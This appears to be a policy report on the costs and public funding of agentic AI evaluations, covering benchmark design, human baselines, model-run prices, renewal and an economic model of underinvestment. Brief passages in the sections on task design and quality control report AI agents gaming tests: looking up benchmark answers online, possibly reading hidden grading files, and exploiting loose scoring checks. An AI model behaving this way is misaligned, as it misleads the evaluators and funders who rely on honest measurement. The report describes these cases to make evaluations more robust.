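# Public funding for AI evaluation bodies, datasets and testbeds

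## What agentic evaluations are and who makes them now

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves, with results that others can use. Developers, customers, investors and regulators all act on these results. Regulators depend on them heavily because they cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and have to work from public signals such as test scores (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Governments now pay for some of this testing. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Commerce Department runs a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

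Much of the new demand is for agentic evaluations, in which the AI system uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to complete a task over many steps. Specialists have not agreed on what makes a system "agentic". In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) list definitions based on tool use, the capacity to perceive and plan, or continual learning, and recommend treating agency as a matter of degree. The practical difference for someone paying for a test is that somebody has to build an environment for the agent to act in.

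### An expense claim as a test

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 computer tasks. In one, the agent must file a reimbursement claim in an old-fashioned web portal called ExpenseFlow. It sees screenshots of a desktop computer, sends mouse and keyboard commands, and may ask the user questions. It has at most 500 steps.

The task environment is everything the agent interacts with, such as simulated computers, files, websites or people. Here it includes a guideline document with the account codes, a mailbox with receipts and e-tickets, a bank site showing the travel charges, and an earlier expense report where the agent must find the employee's personal details. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of such websites because live ones change their layout and block automated visitors. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and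 change what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. A second language model plays the user and answers only from facts the designers supplied.

A scoring program then inspects the state in which the agent has left the machine. It compares that state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average across the benchmark, and ignores the order in which the agent reached them. Most checks are ordinary code. A language model judges what code cannot, such as whether an email suits its context, and accounts for 11.5% of the total score. *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the benchmark to test a method for self-improving agents, gives the two summary measures as formulas. If task $i$ earns a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and there are $N$ tasks, then

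$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

The second formula counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. With equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that passes 26 of 27 adds 0.96 to the first sum and nothing to the second. In June 2026 the best system in XLANG Lab's runs, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. On the expense claim, agents read the rules and checked the bank charges, then submitted reports with wrong fields or missing documents.

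The last ingredient is the human baseline, the time and success rate of skilled people on the same task. Two annotators timed each task in OSWorld 2.0, and the median across the benchmark was about 1.6 hours. Two timings per task is a small sample, and the lab dropped tasks that proved infeasible, so human success was closer to a requirement for including a task than a measured rate. The times are still useful as a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, while no model in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But only 11% of the tasks that people finish within half an hour were also easy for the agents.

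*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, checked the papers for about fifteen well-known agentic benchmarks and found clear human completion times for each difficulty level in only one, GAIA's.

A question-and-answer benchmark needs almost none of this apparatus, since it consists of a file of questions and an answer key. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that researchers could download older tests of this kind, such as the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, to a laptop and run them within a few hours. XLANG Lab had to host 31 websites and run many virtual desktops in parallel on rented cloud machines. Repetition also matters more for agents, because their behaviour can vary from run to run and, as Tabassi and colleagues note, a single accuracy score hides that variation.

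### Developing, conducting and interpreting

Producing a usable evaluation result takes three kinds of work, and different parties can do and pay for each. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines developing an evaluation as creating an assessment of the capabilities and safeguards of one or more models. The developer starts with a risk or use that someone cares about and turns it into a question that a test can plausibly answer, then designs the tasks, the scoring criteria and the methods for drawing out a model's best performance. For OSWorld 2.0, a small group of trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks, including the files, the environment and the scoring code. They then had to search for loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scoring code checks only the waypoints, an agent can earn credit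 for a driving route.

Conducting an evaluation means running it on a particular system, and the person who runs it makes choices that affect the score. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks when it could send several commands per step and 13.9% when limited to one. *RSIAgent* used a later release of the benchmark and a subset of 82 tasks, and counted one task as a zero after its setup failed. Both papers report "OSWorld 2.0" scores, but the scores come from different tests.

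Interpreting an evaluation means working out what its result implies for a decision. For example, "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network in which, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), an agent with standard hacking tools tries to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, and the score depends on how many milestones the agent reaches. UK AISI presents this cyber range as its own work, but the security company SpecterOps apparently did at least part of the development. Its datasheet *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026) quotes the institute's thanks for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind the institute's research on multi-step attacks. UK AISI and CAISI later used the range together to test Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model completed the attack in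 one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had given it initial access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable. Deciding whether a hospital or a bank should worry about one success in ten under those conditions requires more than the test score.

An evaluation's funder can be separate from both the organisation that runs it and the one that uses the results. The charity Founders Pledge describes a $200,000 grant to the non-profit Apart Research for a six-month task force that evaluates manipulation by AI systems. The EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, is to interpret and use the results.

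Published views differ on how far the work should be split. Thurnherr and colleagues describe the boundaries as blurry. Some methods for drawing out a model's abilities need repeated adjustment to that model, so developing the test takes as much access as running it, and interpreting the result accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues nearly the opposite, that producing a piece of evidence and analysing a body of evidence require different skills and that there is little gain from housing both in one organisation. Good records would address much of the first concern without requiring a single organisation to do all the work. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that such records state who the evaluator is, the scope and method of the test, what access the evaluator had,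 how the evaluator protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. A funder who buys the three kinds of work separately also has to pay for that documentation.

### What public money can buy

Public money can fund an organisation, a dataset or a testbed, and these differ in how long they stay useful. Staff at an organisation such as UK AISI can take up new questions as new models appear, for as long as its budget lasts.

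A dataset is a collection of tasks with their files and scoring rules. XLANG Lab has released its 108 tasks together with the websites, the environment and recordings of agents at work, so other groups can run the benchmark themselves if they have the machines and people. They also depend on someone to maintain the tasks. The lab ran its published experiments on a release dated 24 June 2026, and another release was out by 8 August.

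A testbed is a maintained facility with environments, data, computing power and staff, where many parties can have systems tested. SpecterOps sells something close to this, with dozens of ready-made attack scenarios that it hosts and manages for governments and AI companies. The claim of neutrality is the vendor's own. Public efforts have been more modest. Weidinger and colleagues name two that they call nascent: Inspect, UK AISI's software platform for running evaluations, and ARIA, a pilot by the US measurement agency NIST. Evaluators run Inspect on their own machines, so it is a component of a testbed rather than a whole facility.

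Evaluation bodies, datasets and testbeds are used together. UK AISI, for example, relied on a contractor for a test environment and then shared it with a foreign counterpart. A funder that pays for only one of the three will usually need somebody else to supply the others.

### Who makes evaluations now

AI developers test their own models before release and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also decide when to involve third parties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with third parties on certain deeper tests "when available and feasible". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a market in which the leading companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. Legislators have begun to limit that discretion. According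 to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the outside evaluators as a small number of specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a small number of government agencies, such as CAISI and UK AISI. The private organisations include non-profits, such as METR, and companies, such as Irregular. University groups design benchmarks that others run. A prominent example is Stanford's HELM, a broad suite of tests for language models. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, government bodies also work together through a network formed in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation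 and Science.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) provides the best count of who makes these evaluations. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal to the developers, which leaves roughly 166 with outside involvement. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to test. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these evaluators, and the paper found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

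These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, which is incomplete. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, names its donors on its *Funders* page, which is more open than most but lists only gifts of $70,000 or more. The page also shows how important a single funder can be. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support in October 2026.

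Developers also write the system cards themselves, and Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they can promote findings by choosing what to feature in them. The 68% is therefore a share of the testing that developers chose to cite, and it would miss a government test that no card mentions. It also counts a short quiz the same as a simulated network attack, so it doesn't show who does more of the agentic testing.

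A second mapping, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked beyond system cards and compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously. Developers do most of the evaluating that their system cards cite, but they may not do most of it on subjects that don't help sell products.

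Influence over benchmarks is also concentrated. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that three countries produce 83% of the benchmarks in a public registry. It also estimated the inequality of authority among benchmarks at 0.89, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (total concentration). That estimate relies on inferred links between benchmarks, authors and institutions, so the finding that authority is concentrated is more reliable than the exact figure.

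A public funder entering this field has to make several decisions in order, because each answer limits the next. The funder needs to estimate what the evaluation will cost, including upkeep, before asking whether developers, customers or donors would pay for it anyway. If they would not, the funder has to choose a builder, considering who has the expertise and who has a stake in the score. It then has to decide whether several users can share one dataset or testbed. The money may come from a legislature, from donors or from a charge on developers, and each source puts a different pressure on the evaluator. The funder needs to know where that pressure will come from before it can write sensible safeguards for independence, access and publication.

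## Estimating what an agentic evaluation costs

A funder who commissions an agentic evaluation first pays for a threat or use model, which states the harm or use that the results should inform. The funder then pays for task design, environments, expert labour, human baselines, model runs, grading, quality control, security and renewal. Most design costs arise once per edition of the test. Model runs recur with each new model, and security and maintenance continue for as long as anyone uses the test. The test needs renewal when the tasks become too easy for current systems or when someone finds faults in them. Tabassi and colleagues warn that these costs limit who can evaluate and which forms of evaluation can last.

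Benchmark teams often report what they paid for model runs, because AI companies bill for them by the amount of text processed. But they seldom put a price on their own working time, which is usually the larger cost when tasks are long and need experts.

### Choosing, designing and building the tasks

Writing a threat or use model may take few hours, but it needs someone with long experience of the field. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, is a benchmark of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems for it from the 652 unsolved ones in his online catalogue, based on their significance and difficulty (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). None of the projects in this section gives a separate cost for this step.

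Choosing tasks without a strict rule can change an evaluation's result, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) illustrates. The non-profit estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. After METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

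Each task then needs much more than an instruction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* that every hand-made task in their command-line benchmark required a plausible project, a reproducible solution, robust hidden tests and a grader that awards partial credit. Twenty experts built 138 tasks for *AgencyBench* (2026), and a separate panel sent each task back for revision unless all four members approved it.

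One of the few figures for labour hours comes from *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that judge other agents' work on computers. The project budgeted 1,960 hours for 850 recorded tasks and exceeded the budget because calibration added review passes. The recordings last 166 hours, so each recorded hour took at least about twelve hours of paid labour. The tasks averaged only about twelve minutes, so this ratio is only a rough guide to longer ones.

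Environments such as cyber ranges and XLANG Lab's 31 hosted websites add engineering costs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that even setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person-week before they built common software for the job. Their software also cut running time from weeks to hours by spreading runs over hundreds of virtual machines. It is open source, so a later funder can avoid some of that expense.

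### Why expert time is scarce

Someone who designs hard tasks must know a profession well and understand how AI systems fail. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add that the designer must work in areas that written rules don't cover and where specialists may disagree about the right answer. They argue that hiring thousands of less expert annotators can't replace such designers, because it produces mostly easy and medium items, which no longer distinguish between the leading systems.

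Esposito and Zhang used pay data on over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through the platform micro1. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Esposito and Zhang sorted the tasks into quarters by difficulty and found that this premium was about 28 percentage points higher in the hardest quarter than in the easiest, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. A lawyer whose main job pays $100 an hour could, for example, earn $105 an hour on the easiest tasks and $133 on the hardest.

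The figure warrants caution because it comes from one commercial platform, whose business is supplying expert labour. Esposito is also the platform's chief economist, according to his profiles at Tech Policy Press and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, and the working paper does not mention the post. The data come from a companion manuscript in preparation, so outsiders cannot easily check them. They also cover AI training and evaluation work in general, and designing an agentic task may pay differently.

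The direction of the finding is still plausible. Epoch AI says its main cost for another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is paying mathematicians, because the problems and the programs that check them take so much labour. But Esposito and Zhang go further and assume that the cost of a task rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. A pay gap between the hardest and easiest quarters of tasks is consistent with that assumption, but it doesn't establish how steeply the cost rises.

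### Human baselines

METR's best-known figure for the cost of baselines is now dated. In a discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers behind METR's 2025 paper said that the organisation had spent over $150,000 on timing people. It had spent more on rewards for task writers and on baselining infrastructure. The paper's suite had 170 tasks, including many that take a person seconds or minutes.

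Human baselines are much more expensive for long tasks. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Estimating task times is cheaper than measuring them, but the estimates can be unreliable. The task contributor had to recruit a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's dataset gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard one. Measured times make difficult tasks look shorter than they are, because METR mostly stopped people at eight hours and averaged only the successful attempts. Still, the contributor found that excluding all the tasks with estimated times barely changed METR's headline trend.

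A funder also has to decide whose time to measure. The people METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but they start with as little context as a new hire or freelancer would. An employee who already knows the project might need far less time.

Ordinary office tasks are cheaper. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that timing one person on each of its 110 web and document tasks would cost $4,950, at three hours a task and $15 an hour, before platform fees. The project still reported no controlled human baseline.

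### Model runs

In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 to run nine models through nine existing benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs. That is less than $2 a run, and it covers only computing, because others had already designed the tasks. By March 2026 their leaderboard held 242 evaluations, each of one agent on one benchmark, at a total cost of about $46,000 (Ndzomga, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*). The price per task on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory.

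The cost was low partly because the leaderboard did not repeat runs. Ndzomga notes that it used at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of scaffold and model once. In October 2026, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counted 29,923 runs in the leaderboard's data but still found many combinations missing, because agent evaluations are expensive.

Some agentic tests are cheap. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a suite of 555 tasks in simulated business systems, the metered cost of testing one model ranged from about $5 to $191. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest accuracy and cost $16, while Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower and cost $191. These figures exclude the cost of the language models that simulate users and judge the results, so a funder would pay somewhat more.

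Longer tasks cost more. Li and colleagues report an average of $48.40 per task in October 2026, across 15 models and 77 tasks. Running all 77 tasks cost between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive, at about $397 a task, and accounted for roughly half of the total cost across all models.

Li and colleagues stopped each run after three hours to limit the cost. A one-hour limit would have been cheaper, but it would have stopped 42% of the successful runs before they reached a solution and moved Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth.

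Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each FrontierMath Erdős problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever came first. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in a benchmark run that cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, which brought the number of problems solved to five. The compute for all attempts cost over $220,000. For one of the added problems, the two successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384, both above the original $300 limit. The score therefore depends on the spending limit, and a funder who sets a low limit will learn less about what a determined user could achieve.

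Evaluators can reduce costs by running only some of the tasks. Ndzomga tested a rule that keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. It cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and largely preserves the ranking of agents. Predictions of their scores are much less reliable, especially when the scaffold changes. The method therefore suits a leaderboard better than a government body that wants to know whether a system can do something dangerous. Someone also has to run earlier agents on the full set first to find out which tasks qualify.

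### Grading, quality control and security

Automatic grading is mostly a one-off design cost and keeps each later run cheap, but it narrows what a test can measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR itself lists automatic scoring among the systematic differences between its tasks and real work. The trade-off is more extreme in FrontierMath Erdős. A program checks every proof, so grading needs almost no expert time, but the AI system has to write its proof in the formal language Lean. One earlier AI result on an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

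As in OSWorld 2.0, a pass-or-fail grade hides partial progress that the funder has paid to observe. On 30 of the tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, models averaged 0.22 under pass-or-fail scoring and 0.65 with partial credit. METR has tried another graded measure, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR adds up the costs of AI, computing and human labour in one currency to find the budget beyond which a person becomes cheaper than the agent. Such measures take more work to build than a pass-or-fail check.

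Quality control is a recurring cost because some faults appear only after the runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent what they call a significant amount on evaluations with one scaffold, then had to discard the results when an automated reading of the logs showed that the scaffold had leaked test data. In other logs, they found agents looking up the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Li and colleagues had to fix three defects in their testing software and also checked whether successful runs had accessed hidden grading files. A funder should expect to pay people to read logs and to pay to repeat some runs.

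Security spending covers keeping tasks secret, restricting access and isolating the agents. Tasks that are held out so developers cannot train on them are hard to protect when outsiders write them. METR's contributor points out that METR could not have detected whether the contributor reused the ideas elsewhere. Requiring secrecy also reduces the number of usable tasks. Only 32 of the 170 tasks in METR's 2025 suite counted as fully private in the contributor's analysis, and METR's researcher calculated that using those alone would widen the error bars by a factor of about $\sqrt{170/32} \approx 2.3$. Containing agents that can attack real computers also adds to the cost. None of these projects publishes what it spends on security.

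### Renewal

Esposito and Zhang give a simple expression for how useful a task is in telling leading systems apart:

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c_t)(1 - z_j).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$, $c_t$ is the capability of the leading systems at time $t$, and $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or models already know the task. The function $\phi$ peaks at zero, where the difficulty of the task matches the capability of the systems. A task loses value when systems improve past it and also when it leaks. It can be too hard as well: four of the five models in Epoch AI's first Erdős run scored 0%, so the benchmark could not rank them. (Esposito and Zhang use the same framework to argue that private producers invest too little in such tests.)

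Benchmarks can saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup with context-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated 14 months after its launch.

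Test items can also lose value when others publish solutions. All 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős were open in August 2026, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The solved problems can still test models whose training data predate the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can remove the solved problems, but this shrinks the benchmark.

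METR, by contrast, has too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks run 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. Adding long tasks improves the measurement. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper error bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

Renewal also includes repairing faulty tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another software-repair benchmark, are broken. In under a year, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised another 53, together 40% of the suite. The typical reasons were that a description was confusing, an agent could cheat or the scoring code had errors. Thirteen of the revisions changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a human. After a revision, older models have to be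 rerun on the new suite if their results are to remain comparable. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in part because developers no longer offered some of the others.

### A worked budget

Suppose a public body wants 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours, and wants to test six models in the first year. Every input below is an assumption, chosen to show how the costs combine.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost | When it recurs |
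|---|---|---:|---|
| Task design | 200 hours per task at $150 an hour | $1,500,000 | When tasks need replacing |
| Human baselines | 3 per task, 16 hours each at $150 an hour | $360,000 | When tasks need replacing |
| Model runs | 6 models, 10 runs per task at $100 a run | $300,000 | With new models |
| Fixed staff and security | One year | $1,000,000 | Every year |
| **Total** | | **$3,160,000** | |

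Design here includes the environment, the scoring code and the review of each task. The fixed staff write the threat model, maintain the systems and read the logs. The same budget as a formula is

$$C = Nw(h + bt) + Nmrp + F,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $w$ the hourly rate, $h$ the design hours per task, $b$ the number of baselines per task and $t$ the hours each one takes. For the runs, $m$ is the number of models, $r$ the runs per task and $p$ the price of a run. $F$ is the fixed cost.

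The 200 design hours come to 12.5 per hour of task time, close to the minimum of about twelve that *AgentHorizon* implies. This gives the estimate some support, although the tasks in *AgentHorizon* were much shorter and simpler. The baseline figure may be too low because it assumes that every attempt succeeds. If half failed, three usable times per task would cost $720,000.

If the suite lasts 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, replacing its $1.86m of tasks and baselines costs about $1.6m a year. Staff and model runs bring the total for each later year to about $2.9m, nearly as much as the first. If the suite lasted only six months, replacement alone would cost $3.7m a year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version of a system that the evaluator tested. On that view, the number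 of runs could well grow as developers release more updates.

Doubling one input at a time shows where the first-year budget is most sensitive.

| Change | Added cost | New total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 tasks instead of 50 | $2,160,000 | $5,320,000 |
| $300 an hour instead of $150 | $1,860,000 | $5,020,000 |
| 400 design hours per task instead of 200 | $1,500,000 | $4,660,000 |
| $2m for staff and security instead of $1m | $1,000,000 | $4,160,000 |
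| 6 baselines per task instead of 3 | $360,000 | $3,520,000 |
| $200 a run instead of $100 | $300,000 | $3,460,000 |

The number of tasks affects the total most, followed by the hourly rate. Pay premiums matter less than a reader might expect from the table. If $150 were the rate for the easiest work and the hardest work cost 28% more, the budget would rise by about $520,000. If 30% of the tasks proved broken and the body had to replace them completely, replacing them would cost a similar amount, $558,000, though many repairs would cost less than a new task.

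Doubling treats all the inputs as equally uncertain, but the price of a run has by far the widest range. The assumed $100 is reasonable for a mixed group of models with a three-hour limit. If one of the six models were GPT-6 Astra, at $397 a task, and the other five each cost about $23, the average for the other models Li and colleagues tested, the mean would be $86. But if all six cost as much as Astra, the runs would cost $1.2m. Epoch AI's roughly 190 attempts with Astra averaged over $1,100, and at that price the 3,000 runs here would cost $3.3m, more than everything else in the budget combined.

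A funder can control much of this by limiting spending per run, testing fewer models or repeating only the runs whose results vary. Ndzomga's filter, by contrast, would save between $132,000 and $210,000 at the assumed price, or only 4 to 7% of the total, because it reduces the number of runs but not the cost of designing the tasks.

### Whether AI can make the tasks cheaper

AI systems can already write some test tasks cheaply. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well simulated agents reason about what others know, reports that generating a task cost $0.74 and that each accepted task cost $9.70, because it took about 13 attempts to get one. At that price, 50 tasks would cost $485. But software could check whether those tasks were sound, and an agent finished one in about 16 minutes on average, whereas a 16-hour professional task with ambiguous documents can't be checked so easily.

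Projects with more realistic tasks tend to use AI less to create them. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), professionals write tasks based on their own work, using authentic files. An AI agent audits each draft before two people review it. The audit might save the reviewers time, but a professional still has to write each task.

If AI assistance halved the design hours in the worked budget, the first-year total would fall from $3.16m to $2.41m, and the yearly cost of replacement from about $1.6m to $0.95m. A 90% reduction in design hours would bring the first-year total down to $1.81m. Even if task design were free, baselines, runs, staff and security would cost $1.66m.

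Those savings last only if the cheaper tasks stay useful for about as long as the more expensive ones. Halving design hours would cut the cost of a full replacement from $1.86m to $1.11m, but it would save nothing on renewal if the new suite lasted less than about 8.4 months instead of 14. With a 90% reduction in design hours, the break-even point would be 3.8 months.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives some reason to worry that automatically built tasks may be easier for agents. Li and colleagues used a largely automated procedure to build 30 of its tasks, which show the agent examples of how a working piece of scientific or engineering software behaves and ask it to reproduce that behaviour in unseen cases. By the benchmark's near-complete standard, GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of those 30 tasks when the benchmark appeared, but only 13 of the other 47, nearly all of which people had designed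 individually. This is only one benchmark, and other automated methods may produce harder tasks. Before committing the full design budget, a funder could pay for a small batch of both automated and individually designed tasks and compare their cost per month of useful life.

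## Deciding whether private actors will pay

A test suite like the one in the worked budget, which costs about $3m a year, can be good value for everyone who relies on its results and still lose money for the organisation that builds it. Whether an organisation decides to build a test depends on appropriability, the share of the test's total value to society that the organisation can capture as income or other benefit. If that share is high, companies will probably build the test anyway, and public money would only replace theirs. If it is low, they may build a weaker test or none at all.

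### Why a private producer would spend too little

Esposito and Zhang make the argument for public money explicitly. The producer of a hard benchmark pays the experts, checks the tasks and replaces those that leak. Researchers, regulators, companies choosing a system and the wider public all use the results. Most of them pay the producer nothing, and one person's use of a published score doesn't stop others from using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists similar benefits of third-party testing, which can check developers' claims, support purchasing decisions and increase public trust.

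The formal model compares a private producer with an imaginary planner who counts the benefits to everyone. Let $I$ be the investment in a benchmark and $B$ its validity, which is roughly how well it tells leading systems apart. $V(B)$ is the value of that validity to society, and $C(I)$ is the cost. The planner invests until one more unit of investment adds only as much value as it costs. The producer does the same calculation but receives only a share $\alpha$ of the value, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1:

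$$\text{Planner: } V'(B)\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I), \qquad \text{Producer: } \alpha V'(B)\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I).$$

At every level of investment, the producer gains less from the next unit than society does, so the producer stops earlier.

A simple case puts numbers on this. Suppose a test is worth $2v\sqrt{I}$ to society, so that each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before, and that its cost is just $I$. The planner maximises $2v\sqrt{I} - I$, while the producer maximises $2\alpha v\sqrt{I} - I$. Setting each derivative to zero gives

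$$I_{\text{planner}} = v^2, \qquad I_{\text{producer}} = \alpha^2 v^2.$$

If v² is $10m and α is 0.3, the planner would spend $10m on a test worth $20m. The producer would spend $0.9m on a test worth $6m, collect $1.8m of that value and net $0.9m. Society's net gain would be $5.1m with the producer's test, compared with $10m with the planner's.

In the example so far, the producer can build a small test for a small sum. But agentic tests usually require a large outlay before anyone can run them. In the worked budget, tasks and human baselines alone cost $1.86m. Suppose the test also has a fixed development cost of $2m. The producer's best return before that cost is still $0.9m, so building the test would lose $1.1m. The producer therefore builds no test, rather than one that is too small, even though society would have gained $8m from the planner's version.

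The outcome depends heavily on α, as the same case shows with other values.

| Share captured (α) | Producer's spending beyond the fixed cost | Producer's return after the fixed cost | Net gain to society |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | None (would be $0.9m) | Would be –$1.1m | $0 |
| 0.4 | None (would be $1.6m) | Would be –$0.4m | $0 |
| 0.5 | $2.5m | $0.5m | $5.5m |
| 0.7 | $4.9m | $2.9m | $7.1m |
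| 0.9 | $8.1m | $6.1m | $7.9m |

The producer builds the test only if α²v² covers the fixed cost, which here requires an α of at least about 0.45. Society gets nothing below that threshold and more than half of the possible gain just above it. A funder therefore needs to know whether α is above the threshold more than it needs a precise value.

Public money doesn't have to cover the whole cost. With α at 0.3, the producer would be willing to build if it received a grant of $1.1m, but it would spend only $0.9m beyond the fixed cost, and society would gain $3.1m. If the funder instead paid 70% of all spending beyond the fixed cost, that spending would reach the full $10m. The public would pay $7m of it, and society would gain $8m. Real funders don't know α, so they can't set the rate this exactly. Requiring the producer to publish everything would also lower α, because the producer would have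 less to sell.

### What the model assumes

Esposito and Zhang's conclusion follows from their assumption that α is below 1. They do not measure α, and they list its actual value among the open questions. Their proof works as well for 0.99 as for 0.01, so the model is no evidence of how large the gap is. In the simple case without a fixed cost, an α of 0.9 would cost society only $0.1m. Esposito and Zhang also call for sustained public investment in expert-made tests. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, a talent platform that supplies the kind of labour such investment would buy.

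The other assumptions are more ordinary. Extra spending improves the test, each improvement adds less value than the last, and costs rise at an increasing rate. The simple case uses a constant cost per unit, which doesn't change the direction of the result. The model has a single producer that cares only about its own return, so it leaves out donors and academics who build tests for other reasons. It also applies the same α to all spending, but a developer might capture little of a test's total value and nearly all the value of the last improvement, in which case it would invest about the right amount.

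The planner is also idealised, since it knows what the test is worth and faces no budget fights or political pressure. Real governments often neglect evaluation too. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that the US Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time employees dedicated to evaluating its programmes. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 uses of AI in 2024 that could affect people's rights, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. Private underinvestment is a reason to consider public funding, but it doesn't guarantee that a government would spend the money better.

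### What private money already buys

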